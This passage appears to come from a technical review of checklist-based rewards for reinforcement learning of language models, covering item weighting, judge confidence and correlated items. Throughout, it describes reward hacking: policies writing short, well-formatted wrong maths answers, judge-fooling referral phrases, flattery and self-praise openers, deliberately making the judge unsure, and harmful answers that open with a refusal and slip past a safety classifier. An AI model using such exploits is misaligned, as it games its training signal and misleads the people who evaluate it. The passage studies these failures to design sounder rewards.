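They then measured how often a reference judge rated a response to a harmful prompt as harmful even though Jev had passed it with at least 93% confidence. The two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the rollouts but did not influence the training. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299.

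| Reward and seed | Confidently passed harm, Qwen3Guard | Confidently passed harm, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, seed 42 | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| Probability, seed 43 | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Binary, seed 42 | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| Binary, seed 43 | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |

The policy wrote more of the harmful responses that Jev confidently missed when trained with the binary reward, and fewer with the probability reward. If rewarding confidence were the main danger, we would expect the opposite. Both rewards made the policy safer on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 28.7% to 4.0% and 15.3% with the probability reward, and to 16.3% and 16.7% with the binary reward. A developer who looked only at HarmBench would have missed the growing problem under the binary reward.

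Ties are probably part of the explanation. For harmful prompts, all eight rewards were identical in 92% of the groups with the binary score, compared with 70% to 75% with the probability score. The probability reward still distinguished between some responses that the binary reward scored the same. This seems more important than the size of the binary signal in the remaining groups, which Lee and colleagues describe as oversized because its standard deviation was about 0.41 early in training, compared with 0.06 for probabilities. Their GRPO setup divided by the standard deviation, so this difference shouldn't have made the updates larger.

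The increase under the binary reward was statistically significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, and only when Qwen3Guard was the judge. The reference judges also overestimate this kind of harm. When two people labelled late rollouts from other probability runs, they judged as harmful only 13.3% of the responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged. Nobody checked the binary runs in this way.

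Probability scores weren't always safe either. Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, and again used its probability as the reward. When gpt-oss judged harm, the rate of harmful responses that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one seed and less clearly in the other. Most of the responses behind this increase began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of the 310 examples from late in training as unsafe, so a team using it as the only reference would have missed most of them.

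The advantage of probabilities over binary scores may also be smaller for a long checklist. If a policy meets an item 95% of the time, all eight rollouts in a group get the same verdict on it in about 66% of groups. With ten such items that vary independently, the rollouts match on every item in less than 2% of groups. Real items are correlated, so complete ties would be more common than that, but probably still much rarer than with one safety question.

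## Item weights: how they are set and what they change

A checklist writer might give the referral in the fever example a weight of 5 because it matters most. That weight fixes how many points the item is worth. How strongly the item affects training also depends on the judge and the rollouts, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. With yes-or-no verdicts, the reward of rollout $i$ differs from the group's average by

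$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(c_{ik} - \bar c_k)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $\bar c_k$ is the share of rollouts that the judge passes on item $k$. If the judge passes all of them or none, the bracket is zero for every rollout, and the item adds nothing to the advantage however heavy it is. An item has the most influence when the judge passes about half the rollouts.

With other kinds of score, the judge's confidence also affects how much an item counts, because an item's effective weight is its written weight times the reward gain that Fan and colleagues defined. An item with weight 2 and a gain of 12 therefore counts for more than one with weight 5 and a gain of 3.

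Many items have no influence because every rollout in a group gets the same verdict on them. Yazdani and colleagues found that this was true of 52.3% to 80.5% of items, depending on the dataset and the policy. These often include heavy items. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that the policy already meets many important items every time or can't yet meet them at all, and that the items that separate the rollouts aren't necessarily the heaviest.

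### How heavy the referral has to be

Suppose the referral item in the fever example has weight $w$ and the other three items stay at 2 each. Answer P, which only refers the parent to a doctor, scores $w/(w+6)$. Answer Q, which meets the other three items, scores $6/(w+6)$. P scores higher than Q only if $w$ is above 6. The table uses the same four rollouts as before, including R, which meets every item, and S, which meets none.

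| Referral weight | Reward of P | Reward of Q | Advantage of P | Advantage of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.455 | 0.545 | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.538 | 0.462 | +0.11 | −0.11 |
| 12 | 0.667 | 0.333 | +0.45 | −0.45 |

In the earlier group of eight answers like P and eight like Q, raising the weight above 6 swaps the advantages of −1 and +1 between the two kinds of answer. The weight's exact value makes no other difference.

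*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this problem compensation, because under a weighted sum a response can make up for a missed critical item by meeting easier ones. Weights alone prevent this only if the critical item weighs more than all the items a response could meet instead, combined. On a list of 26 items where the other 25 each have weight 1, the critical item needs a weight above 25.

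Such a lopsided weight does less harm under GRPO than it seems to. Once every rollout in a group contains the referral, the item cancels out of the advantage, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the remaining items to full strength. Until then, the verdict on that one item largely decides how the rollouts rank, so the judge needs to score it accurately.

### Equal weights, expert points and model ratings

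Many methods give every item the same weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail on a question about the capital of France. A wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing outscores a plain answer of "Paris", because the two style items together outweigh the one on correctness.

Experts can assign points instead, but they often use a narrow range. AI researchers weighted the 931 items for research reports that Rao and Callison-Burch used, giving 35% of them weight 1, 51% weight 2 and 14% weight 3, the weight for core findings. Core findings carry about 23% of the total weight, so a report that missed all of them but met every other item could still score about 77% on average. HealthBench's points range from -10 to 10, which allows larger differences.

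A language model can also rate the importance of the items. In *From Structure to Validity* (2026), the model that writes the checklist scores each item from 1 to 5, and an item's weight is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. With the same items and verdicts, more elaborate weighting, including the whitened weights covered in the next section, did not consistently improve on these weights. The paper concludes that the design of the items matters more than how they are added up.

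Training results suggest that using a model to set item weights makes little difference. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three policies, comparing equal weights with weights predicted by GPT-4o. The GPT-4o weights lowered the average score over six benchmarks by 0.2 points for the smallest policy and raised it by 0.6 and 0.9 points for the two larger ones.

### Official weights can do worse than equal weights

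Weights can also come from data. In OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues (2024) fitted the weights of their yes-or-no propositions instead of choosing them by hand. Fan and colleagues adopted the same kind of loss. For each pair in which response $a$ should rank above response $b$, training minimizes

$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_b - R_a)$$

so the loss is zero only when the better response leads by at least 1. A small network with 609 parameters reads the judge's scores and the type of each item, then gives each item a positive weight.

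Fan and colleagues compared these learned weights with equal weights and with the PointRubric benchmark's official weights, which are 3 for "hard" items and 1 for "soft" items. The table shows the percentage of test groups that each reward ranked entirely correctly.

| Judge and score | Equal | Official | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, binary | 30.7 | 32.1 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B, log-odds | 75.8 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
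| Mistral-7B, probability | 74.5 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| Mistral-7B, clipped log-odds | 80.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, binary | 56.8 | 58.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, log-odds | 81.6 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, probability | 81.4 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, clipped log-odds | 81.0 | 81.4 | 82.9 |

Across ten settings, including some with an aggregation method not shown here, the official weights lowered accuracy in four and left it unchanged in two. This is surprising because Fan and colleagues used the same weights to compute the correct order, so a perfect judge with binary scores would have reproduced that order exactly. Real scores contain errors, though, and tripling an item's weight also triples the effect of the judge's errors on that item.

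But the losses are small. The percentages imply a test set of about 520 groups, so the largest drop, from 81.4% to 80.4%, is about five groups. The official weights did help with binary scores, probably because they break many of the ties that equal weights produce. So the results are better evidence that these weights barely affect ranking than that they harm it.

Learned weights improved results in nine of the ten settings and did worse on one group in the tenth. The network uses the judge's scores on each item, so it can give less weight to items on which the judge separates good responses from bad ones poorly. It needs labelled responses to learn these weights, and Fan and colleagues warn that it overfits easily. They didn't train a policy with the weights. A policy in training would soon write answers unlike the labelled ones, and an item that had been given a high weight because it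 was reliable could become a good target for reward hacking.

### Comparing items two at a time

Rating a whole checklist at once is a hard task for a model. The method in *Not All Criteria Matter*, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), asks only which of two items matters more for the prompt. It works as follows:

1. The model compares every pair of items twice, with the order swapped. If it prefers the same item both times, ICW records a fixed ratio $\alpha$ in that item's favour. Otherwise it records 1.
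2. The ratios form a matrix $A$, where $a_{ij}$ says how much heavier item $i$ should be than item $j$. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the solution of $Aw = \lambda_{\max} w$ with the largest eigenvalue. If the comparisons agree with each other perfectly, this gives $w_i/w_j = a_{ij}$ for every pair.
3. If they conflict too much, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the model repeats all the comparisons with its earlier reasons in view. ICW keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent.

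A checklist of $K$ items needs $K(K-1)$ comparisons per round, or 650 for a list of 26. But ICW does this only once per prompt, and all the rollouts share the weights.

In the fever example, the model would presumably rate the referral as more important than each of the other three items and rate those three equally. With $\alpha = 2$ the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so Q still beats P by 0.6 to 0.4. P wins only if $\alpha$ is above 3. ICW correctly identifies the most important item, but pairwise comparisons don't show how many lesser items it should outweigh.

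ICW still gave the best ranking accuracy on six sets of answer pairs with known preferences. All methods used the same items and verdicts, so only the weights differed. Average accuracy was 73.0% with equal weights, 73.2% when GPT-4.1 assigned all the weights directly, 74.5% with the coarse importance levels that Gunjal and colleagues used, and 75.7% with ICW. When GPT-4.1 compared all the pairs in one query, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, slightly below equal weights. Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may have helped ICW a little.

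They then trained three policies with GRPO on user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table compares training with equal weights and with ICW. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length and the Arena-Hard figures for style.

| Policy | BiGGen Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 61.5 → 64.8 | 19.1 → 23.5 | 28.6 → 31.5 |
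| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.8 → 73.8 | 33.8 → 37.7 | 56.9 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.7 → 79.8 | 43.7 → 46.4 | 74.2 → 75.2 |

The AlpacaEval results from Yang and colleagues give a hint about reward hacking, which the study didn't measure. Training the 7B policy with equal weights raised its ordinary win rate by 12.5 points but its length-corrected win rate by only 3.8, so much of the apparent improvement seems to have come from longer answers. With ICW the gains were 15.0 and 7.6 points, so a larger share of the improvement remained after the correction. This fits the idea that minor items reward extra material, though language models judged both versions of the benchmark.

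The method also depends on the weighting model correctly identifying which items matter most. Yang and colleagues name healthcare as a field where it may fail to do so, and suggest adding comparisons from experts.

### Weighting by the judge's confidence

In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) weight each item by the judge's certainty rather than the item's importance. Their method doesn't need the judge's probabilities. It asks the judge the same question in six wordings, records the share $\hat v$ of yes answers, and takes the majority answer as the verdict.

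To convert agreement into a weight, they use about 2,000 verdicts with known answers. For each of these, they compute the distance $s_i = |\hat v_i - v_i^*|$ between the share of yes answers and the correct label (1 or 0). A new verdict $\tilde v$ with share $\hat v$ gets the weight

$$\tilde w = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge |\hat v - \tilde v|\}}{N_{\text{cal}} + 1}$$

where $N_{\text{cal}}$ is the number of known verdicts. This is a p-value from conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes few assumptions about the data. If all six wordings agree, the weight is 1. If they split four to two and 20% of the known verdicts were at least that far off, the weight is about 0.2. A final step divides each weight by the sum of the weights for that response.

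Across three judges and five sets of answer pairs, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 13.4 points over equal weights. Using the six wordings only for the majority vote, with equal weights, raised accuracy much less, so most of the benefit came from the weights.

Pan and colleagues also trained two policies, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, for 150 steps on 2,000 prompts from RubricHub. For Qwen3-8B, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 61.9% with equal weights to 76.5% with confidence weights, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 55.1% to 65.7%. For GLM-4-9B, the win rate rose from 30.0% to 48.7% and accuracy from 33.3% to 50.0%.

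The GPQA-Diamond gains can't come from fooling a judge, but they are still hard to explain. When Huang and colleagues changed the weights for the same Qwen3-8B policy, its GPQA-Diamond score changed by only about 1 point. The comparison with equal weights also leaves out the untrained models, so it can't show whether the confidence weights helped or the equal weights did damage.

The method guarantees that the probability that a verdict is correct and also gets a weight of $\alpha$ or less is at most $\alpha$. It doesn't limit how often a wrong verdict gets a high weight, which is the more dangerous error. If a policy finds a phrase that the judge wrongly accepts in all six wordings, that yes counts in full. The guarantee also depends on new verdicts resembling the known ones, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that training can break this assumption.

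Dividing by each response's own total weight could also let a policy raise its score by making the judge unsure about whatever it leaves out. Suppose Q clearly meets its three items and clearly lacks the referral. It scores 3/4. Now add a vague sentence such as "you may want to talk to someone", which the judge accepts as a referral under two of the six wordings. The verdict is still no, but the referral's weight falls to 0.2, so the score rises to 3/3.2, or 0.94. Under equal weights, the score would stay at 3/4. Pan and colleagues didn't test whether policies learn to make the judge unsure in this way.

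### Weights that follow the rollouts

All but the last of the schemes so far fix each item's weight before training. Several methods from 2026 instead recalculate the weights as the policy changes, so that training concentrates on items the policy can still learn from.

POW3R, a method by Tyagi and colleagues, uses the human weights for evaluation but rescales them during training by how much the current rollouts differ on each item. Across three policies and two datasets, it beat GRPO with fixed weights in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The measures were the average checklist reward and the share of prompts on which a response met every required item. Both come from the checklist, so they can't show whether the policy learned to exploit it.

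A related method, DIVA, weights each item by the variance of its scores across responses. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance would be $\bar c_k(1-\bar c_k)$, which is 0.25 when half the responses pass and zero when all pass or all fail.

Yazdani and colleagues tested POW3R and DIVA with Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets. The untrained policy earned 70.0% of the available points, compared with 73.8% after training with fixed weights, 74.7% with POW3R and 73.1% with DIVA. They trained each version only once, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance. The result still suggests that adjusting weights to the rollouts doesn't necessarily improve on fixed weights.

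*Focal Reward* uses a different signal, the room left for improvement. The judge scores each item from 0 to 10 by comparing pairs of rollouts. The method then averages the scores on item $k$, counting the best rollouts more, and divides by 10 to get the item's saturation $P_k$. The new weight is proportional to

$$w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^{2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. An item at 50% saturation thus gets about 25 times the multiplier of an item at 90%.

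This could fix the fever example without anyone finding the right weight in advance. If the best rollouts look like Q, with the referral at 10% saturation and the other items at 90%, the referral's share of the weight rises from 5/11 to nearly 99%. But once the policy usually includes the referral, at 90% saturation, and the other items are at 50%, the referral's share falls to about 3%. A rollout that omits the referral then loses almost no reward, so the policy may start omitting it again, and the weight recovers only after enough of the best rollouts do so. A designer could avoid this by setting a minimum weight for critical items.

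Huang and colleagues report that the method improved the six-benchmark average by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weights. On items where the untrained policy had scored below 5, the pass rate rose from 29–42% to 35–49%. Continuing to update the weights seems essential, because when the new weights were computed once and then frozen, a 7B policy averaged 46.0 on the four general benchmarks, about the same as with equal weights (46.1) and well below the full method (48.6).

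Focal Reward also produced answers 17% to 32% shorter than fixed weights did. Length matters because longer answers contained more false claims in the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues. Fixed weights may keep rewarding polish that the policy already has, and Focal Reward stops doing so. But the policies still wrote 2.3 to 4.9 times as much as before training, and nobody counted the errors in their answers.

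### A case where the hacking is visible

Reward hacking is easier to measure when one part of the reward checks answers against the truth. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with separate rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a limited length. These are reward dimensions rather than checklist items, but a weighted sum combines them the same way.

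With equal weights, the total reward of Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while the share of correct answers fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earned two of the three possible points even though no individual check was wrong. It then had trouble recovering because the rollout groups contained fewer correct answers for GRPO to reinforce.

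Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights from running averages:

$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

Here $K$ is the number of dimensions. $S_i$ is large when dimension $i$ scores below the others, $V_i$ when its scores vary a lot, and $P_i$ when it has stopped improving or is getting worse. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

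| Weights in training | Accuracy | Format | Length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal, fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| 1.5 for accuracy, 0.75 for the others, fixed | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Training with equal weights made the model much worse at mathematics than it was before. Training with adaptive weights made it somewhat better at mathematics, but with worse results on format and length. This is the clearest evidence that changing the weights can reduce hacking, because accuracy was measured against answer keys.

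The comparison with fixed weights is less conclusive than it looks. The fixed weights were 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other two checks, so a correct answer that fails both of those checks earns as much as a wrong answer that passes them. The same tie occurs in the fever example when the referral weight is 6. A fixed weight of 2 or 3 for accuracy might have closed much of the gap.

The collapse also depends on the model. With DeepSeekMath-7B, equal weights raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, and AMRP raised it to 18.6%. On open-ended prompts, where a learned reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence, AMRP added only about half a point. Those three scores usually rise and fall together, leaving little imbalance to correct. Yuan and colleagues warn that the method doesn't check whether the rewards are valid. A checklist for a medical question usually has no item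 that a program can check, so the weights can depend only on the judge's scores.

### When the heavy item is the one the judge gets wrong

Raising an item's weight increases the reward for meeting it and for fooling the judge about it by the same amount. Suppose the judge accepts "see someone if you are worried" as an urgent referral. That phrase earns 5 of 11 points if the item has weight 5, and 12 of 18 if it has weight 12. At the higher weight, the phrase earns more than meeting all the other items, which are worth 6 points together. A real referral earns the same credit as the phrase at either weight.

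So it matters whether judges are reliable on the items that deserve heavy weights. Rao and Callison-Burch's results on core findings and those from HealthBench's physicians on emergency referrals suggest that judges often aren't.

Judge noise can also distort weights based on the rollouts, because it can look like a real difference between answers. If all eight rollouts fail an item but the judge wrongly passes one, the variance of the item's scores is 0.109, and DIVA's rule would give the item 44% of the maximum weight solely because of that error.

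How often this happens depends on the judge. Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 give each verdict three times, and single verdicts differed from the consensus in 1.27% of cases. If these errors were independent, about one in ten items on which eight rollouts really agree would look disputed. GPT-4o-mini passes roughly 15% of the items that medical answers fail, so by the same calculation nearly three in four items that all eight rollouts fail would look disputed. The true figure is probably lower because similar answers tend to trigger the same error, but a policy can learn to exploit errors that repeat.

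The schemes also react differently once a policy finds a phrase that fools the judge. At first only a few rollouts contain the phrase, so their scores on the item differ, and a method like POW3R or DIVA raises the item's weight just as the phrase starts to spread. Once every rollout contains it, the weight drops to zero and the item no longer gives the policy a reason to remove the phrase. Focal Reward treats the item as saturated and lowers its weight, which reduces the incentive to use the phrase but hides that the answers still lack what the item requires. AMRP's volatility term raises the weight of any item with unstable scores. In mathematics, removing the term cut accuracy from 60.7% to 56.3%, but a program did the checking there, so unstable scores reflected the policy and not the judge.

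Judging the same response more than once can separate stable differences between responses from noise in the judge's scores. *RAR^2* (2026) divides the variation in an item's scores this way and uses the result to define the item's reliability. A weight based only on the stable part would no longer reward random errors, but it would still reward consistent ones, because a phrase that misleads the judge every time also produces a stable difference in scores.

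The most useful test would train policies with different weights and have stronger judges check the results, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for different training judges. *MetaRubric* comes close, since it adjusts the weights of groups of items in response to the policy's errors and evaluates the policy with a panel of three stronger judges. But it also rewrites the items during training, so its results can't be credited to the weights alone. In a medical run described in a later section, reweighting the items did not restore the quality of the answers.

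## Correlated items: double counting and shared errors

If three items of weight 2 reward the same sentence about hydration, that sentence earns 6 points and outweighs the referral, which has a weight of 5. Items like these are correlated, meaning the judge tends to pass or fail them together across rollouts.

Good answers tend to meet many items at once, so correlation between items isn't always a fault. Two methods from 2026 use these correlations to set the reward, but they treat the same correlation in opposite ways.

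### Why verdicts rise and fall together

One cause of correlation between items is overlap in meaning. Yang and colleagues, who developed the pairwise weighting method ICW, give an example about longer hours. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. A less informative answer scores higher, even though the judge marks every item correctly, because its one recommendation meets three overlapping items.

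Some designers keep overlapping items on purpose. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), language models in several roles write items for the same prompt. The method removes exact duplicates but keeps similar items, on the grounds that agreement between roles can show that a requirement matters. If three roles write an item for the urgent referral and only one writes an item for each of the easier points, the referral counts three times. With equal weights, answer P (referral only) then scores the same as answer Q (the three easier points).

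Verdicts on items with different meanings are also correlated when they share a cause, such as the overall quality of the answer. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 100 solutions to reasoning problems. Correct solutions met 74.2% of the items labelled "Suggest" and committed 2.5% of the listed pitfalls, while incorrect ones met 24.7% and committed 24.2%. Length is another shared cause, as Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer answers tended to meet more presence items.

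The judge can also make the same error on several items. For example, a confident tone might make it more lenient on every item. Judging items in separate calls, the default in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, keeps one verdict from influencing the next, but the tone could still affect every verdict because the judge reads the same answer in each call.

It is hard to tell how much of a correlation comes from the judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 language models score essays on several traits. The raw correlations between traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge, but most of this reflected real differences in writing ability. Adjusted for ability, the correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The adjusted figures also depend on which raters the statistical model is fitted to. For the same human raters, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the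 model was fitted to humans alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it was fitted to humans and language models together.

An average can also hide errors on particular pairs of items. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges distinguished four qualities of a summary about as sharply as experts did, on average. But one judge, Gemma 3, gave similar scores for coherence and fluency (an agreement of 0.53), while the experts' scores for the two slightly disagreed (−0.17).

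### The effective number of items

Suppose a checklist has $m$ items whose scores each have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $r$. The variance of their sum contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of size $r\sigma^2$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^m X_k\Big) = m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)r]$$

Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the average. An average of $n$ independent items would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of items:

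$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

| Correlation | 10 items | 26 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the items on a checklist have a correlation of $r$ with each other, their effective number can't exceed $1/r$, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred items count as fewer than two independent ones.

Real checklists are less extreme. Yazdani and colleagues measured correlations between verdicts on the same prompt, using 48 rollouts per prompt and GPT-5.5 as the judge. The average was 0.04 for medical checklists and between 0.09 and 0.12 on three other datasets. With 26 items and a correlation of 0.04, the effective number of items is 13. But a checklist with a low average correlation can still contain a few clusters of highly correlated items, and a policy can learn to exploit a single cluster.

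The effective number describes how well averaging removes errors, so it is the right measure when the correlation comes from errors. If the items correlate only because they all reflect quality, and their errors are independent, a higher correlation is good news. The share of the total's variance that comes from quality is then

$$\frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)r}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.91 for ten items correlated at 0.5. *RAR^2* applies the same formula to repeated verdicts on one item, where a high correlation means that the judge consistently distinguishes the answers. A correlation of 0.5 alone can't show whether ten items carry only as much information as fewer than two independent items, or whether together they measure quality very well.

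### How one trick pays several times

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the exploits that appear in checklist training. None is specific to one item. Suppose an answer misses ten equally weighted items, and an opening line praising its own thoroughness raises the chance that the judge wrongly marks each one as met by 10 percentage points. On average, that line adds as much to the score as meeting one item. A phrase that misleads the judge by the same amount on only one item adds a tenth as much.

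Shared errors are also harder to average away. If each of the ten verdicts has an error with standard deviation $s$, the standard deviation of the error in their sum is $3.2s$ when the errors are independent, $7.4s$ when they correlate at 0.5, and $10s$ when they are identical. When errors are shared, one misjudgment can give a few rollouts the highest scores in their group, and GRPO then makes whatever those rollouts contain more likely.

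If a checklist includes three versions of one requirement, a sentence that meets all three earns three rewards. Training then favors that sentence over one that meets a single separate requirement of the same weight, even when the judge scores every item correctly.

### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, address overlap both when they write the items and when they set the weights. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), works as follows:

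1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, then proposes a list of items.
2. If more than two of the samples meet an item, the method treats it as too broad, and the model writes two narrower items.
3. Filters remove new items that contradict an existing item or overlap with one. The overlap filter rejects an item if existing items cover at least 70% of its meaning.
4. Another filter removes items that favour responses from Llama3-8B, a weak model, over responses from GPT-4o.
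5. The loop ends after a set number of rejected proposals, 15 in the main experiments. The method then assigns the weights.

On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, the average checklist grew from 7.4 items to about 20.

The filter in step 4 relies on the stronger model's answers being better. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and recommend switching the filter off in those cases. Many absence items concern these qualities.

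One of their examples shows how overlap can survive the filters. A user asks for the shortest possible sales email for a website-speed service. The initial checklist had seven items, including a 100-word limit, but the final one has 30 and no word limit. Two items reward saying that a faster site ranks higher in search engines, and two more reward tailoring the offer to the recipient's business. Others reward including an analogy, a case study, statistics and a free audit, while only one rewards concise language. An email that met nearly all of them would not be short. Splitting broad items can therefore add to the excess of presence items, even when each new item seems reasonable.

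### The error bound and the whitened weights

Shen and colleagues justify the method with a bound on how often a checklist picks the worse of two answers. Let $Y$ be $+1$ if the first answer is truly better and $-1$ if the second is. Item $k$ gives a verdict $\hat Y_k$ with average $\mu_k Y$, where the edge $\mu_k > 0$ measures how informative the item is. The residual $Z_k = \hat Y_k - \mu_k Y$ is the item's error. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of these errors and $w$ the vector of weights, then

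$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}\right)$$

With equal weights, edges, error variances and error correlations, the bound on the error rate becomes $\exp(-m_{\text{eff}}\,\mu^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $m_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of items. If ten items each pick the better answer about 85% of the time, $\mu^2$ equals $\sigma^2$, and the bound rises from 0.7% when their errors are independent to 40% when their errors correlate at 0.5. The bound is loose, because for one such item it is 61%, while the true error rate is 15%.

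The weights that minimize the bound are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Finding $\mu$ requires knowing which answers are better, and Shen and colleagues have no such labels. They use whitened weights instead:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ turns the item scores into uncorrelated scores with equal variance, which the method then weights equally.

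In the fever example, suppose the three easier items correlate at 0.8 with each other and not at all with the referral. Suppose also that all variances are 1 and there are no importance weights. Each easier item gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{1+2(0.8)} = 0.62$.

| Weighting | Each easier item | Answer Q (all three) | Answer P (referral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Whitened, correlation 0.8 | 0.62 | 1.86 | 1 |
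| Whitened, nearly identical items | 0.58 | 1.73 | 1 |
| $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, correlation 0.8 | 0.38 | 1.15 | 1 |

Q still beats P. Whitening reduces double counting but doesn't account for importance, so the referral gets no extra credit for being the most important item. It also doesn't fully remove double counting, since three near-copies of an item still count as $\sqrt{3}$ items. The last row shows the weights that would minimize the bound if every item were equally informative, and Q wins with those too. Multiplying the whitened weights by the original weights of 5 and 2 would make P win by 5 to 3.7, but Shen and colleagues didn't test this combination.

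Whitening also depends on the items' variances. Among uncorrelated items, it gives the most weight to those on which nearly all answers get the same verdict, the opposite of DIVA's rule. Eight sample responses are too few to produce an invertible covariance matrix for 20 items, so the method needs more responses or an adjusted matrix.

### Better items or better weights?

Shen and colleagues tested their checklists on 350 JudgeBench pairs and about 10,200 human preferences from the PPE dataset. The table shows how often each method picked the preferred answer.

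| Method | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Checklist written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Checklist written with sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights from a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
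| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

The main result is a rise from 55.6% to 73.3% on JudgeBench with GPT-4o. Most of the gain comes from using sample responses to write the checklist items, which reaches 66.8% in a single pass. RRD's splitting and filtering add 3.2 points, and whitening adds another 3.3.

Whitening beat equal weights by 2.5 to 3.7 points in all four settings, but beat weights from a language model by only 0.9 to 1.3 points. On JudgeBench with GPT-4o, the difference between whitening and the language model's weights is about three pairs.

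Running the loop longer gives better evidence that whitening reduces redundancy. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit from 15 to 20 rejected proposals, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%, while accuracy with whitened weights barely changed (73.3% to 73.1%). We would expect this if the later items mostly repeat earlier ones. But all three weightings did best at 15, the limit used for the main JudgeBench results, so those results may slightly overstate accuracy.

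Yang and colleagues' test of ICW also provides an independent check on whitened weights. Average accuracy was 73.0% with equal weights, 74.7% with whitening and 75.7% with ICW. In their training runs, whitening beat equal weights in eight of nine comparisons, and ICW beat whitening in all nine. Removing redundancy seems to help, but taking importance into account helps somewhat more.

Shen and colleagues also trained two policies on 4,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The training reward of Qwen3-4B rose by about 150% to 160% with whitened weights and by 10% to 20% with earlier checklist methods, but these gains aren't comparable because each run measured its reward with its own checklist. RRD splits any item that many sample responses meet, so its rewards probably start lower and have more room to grow.

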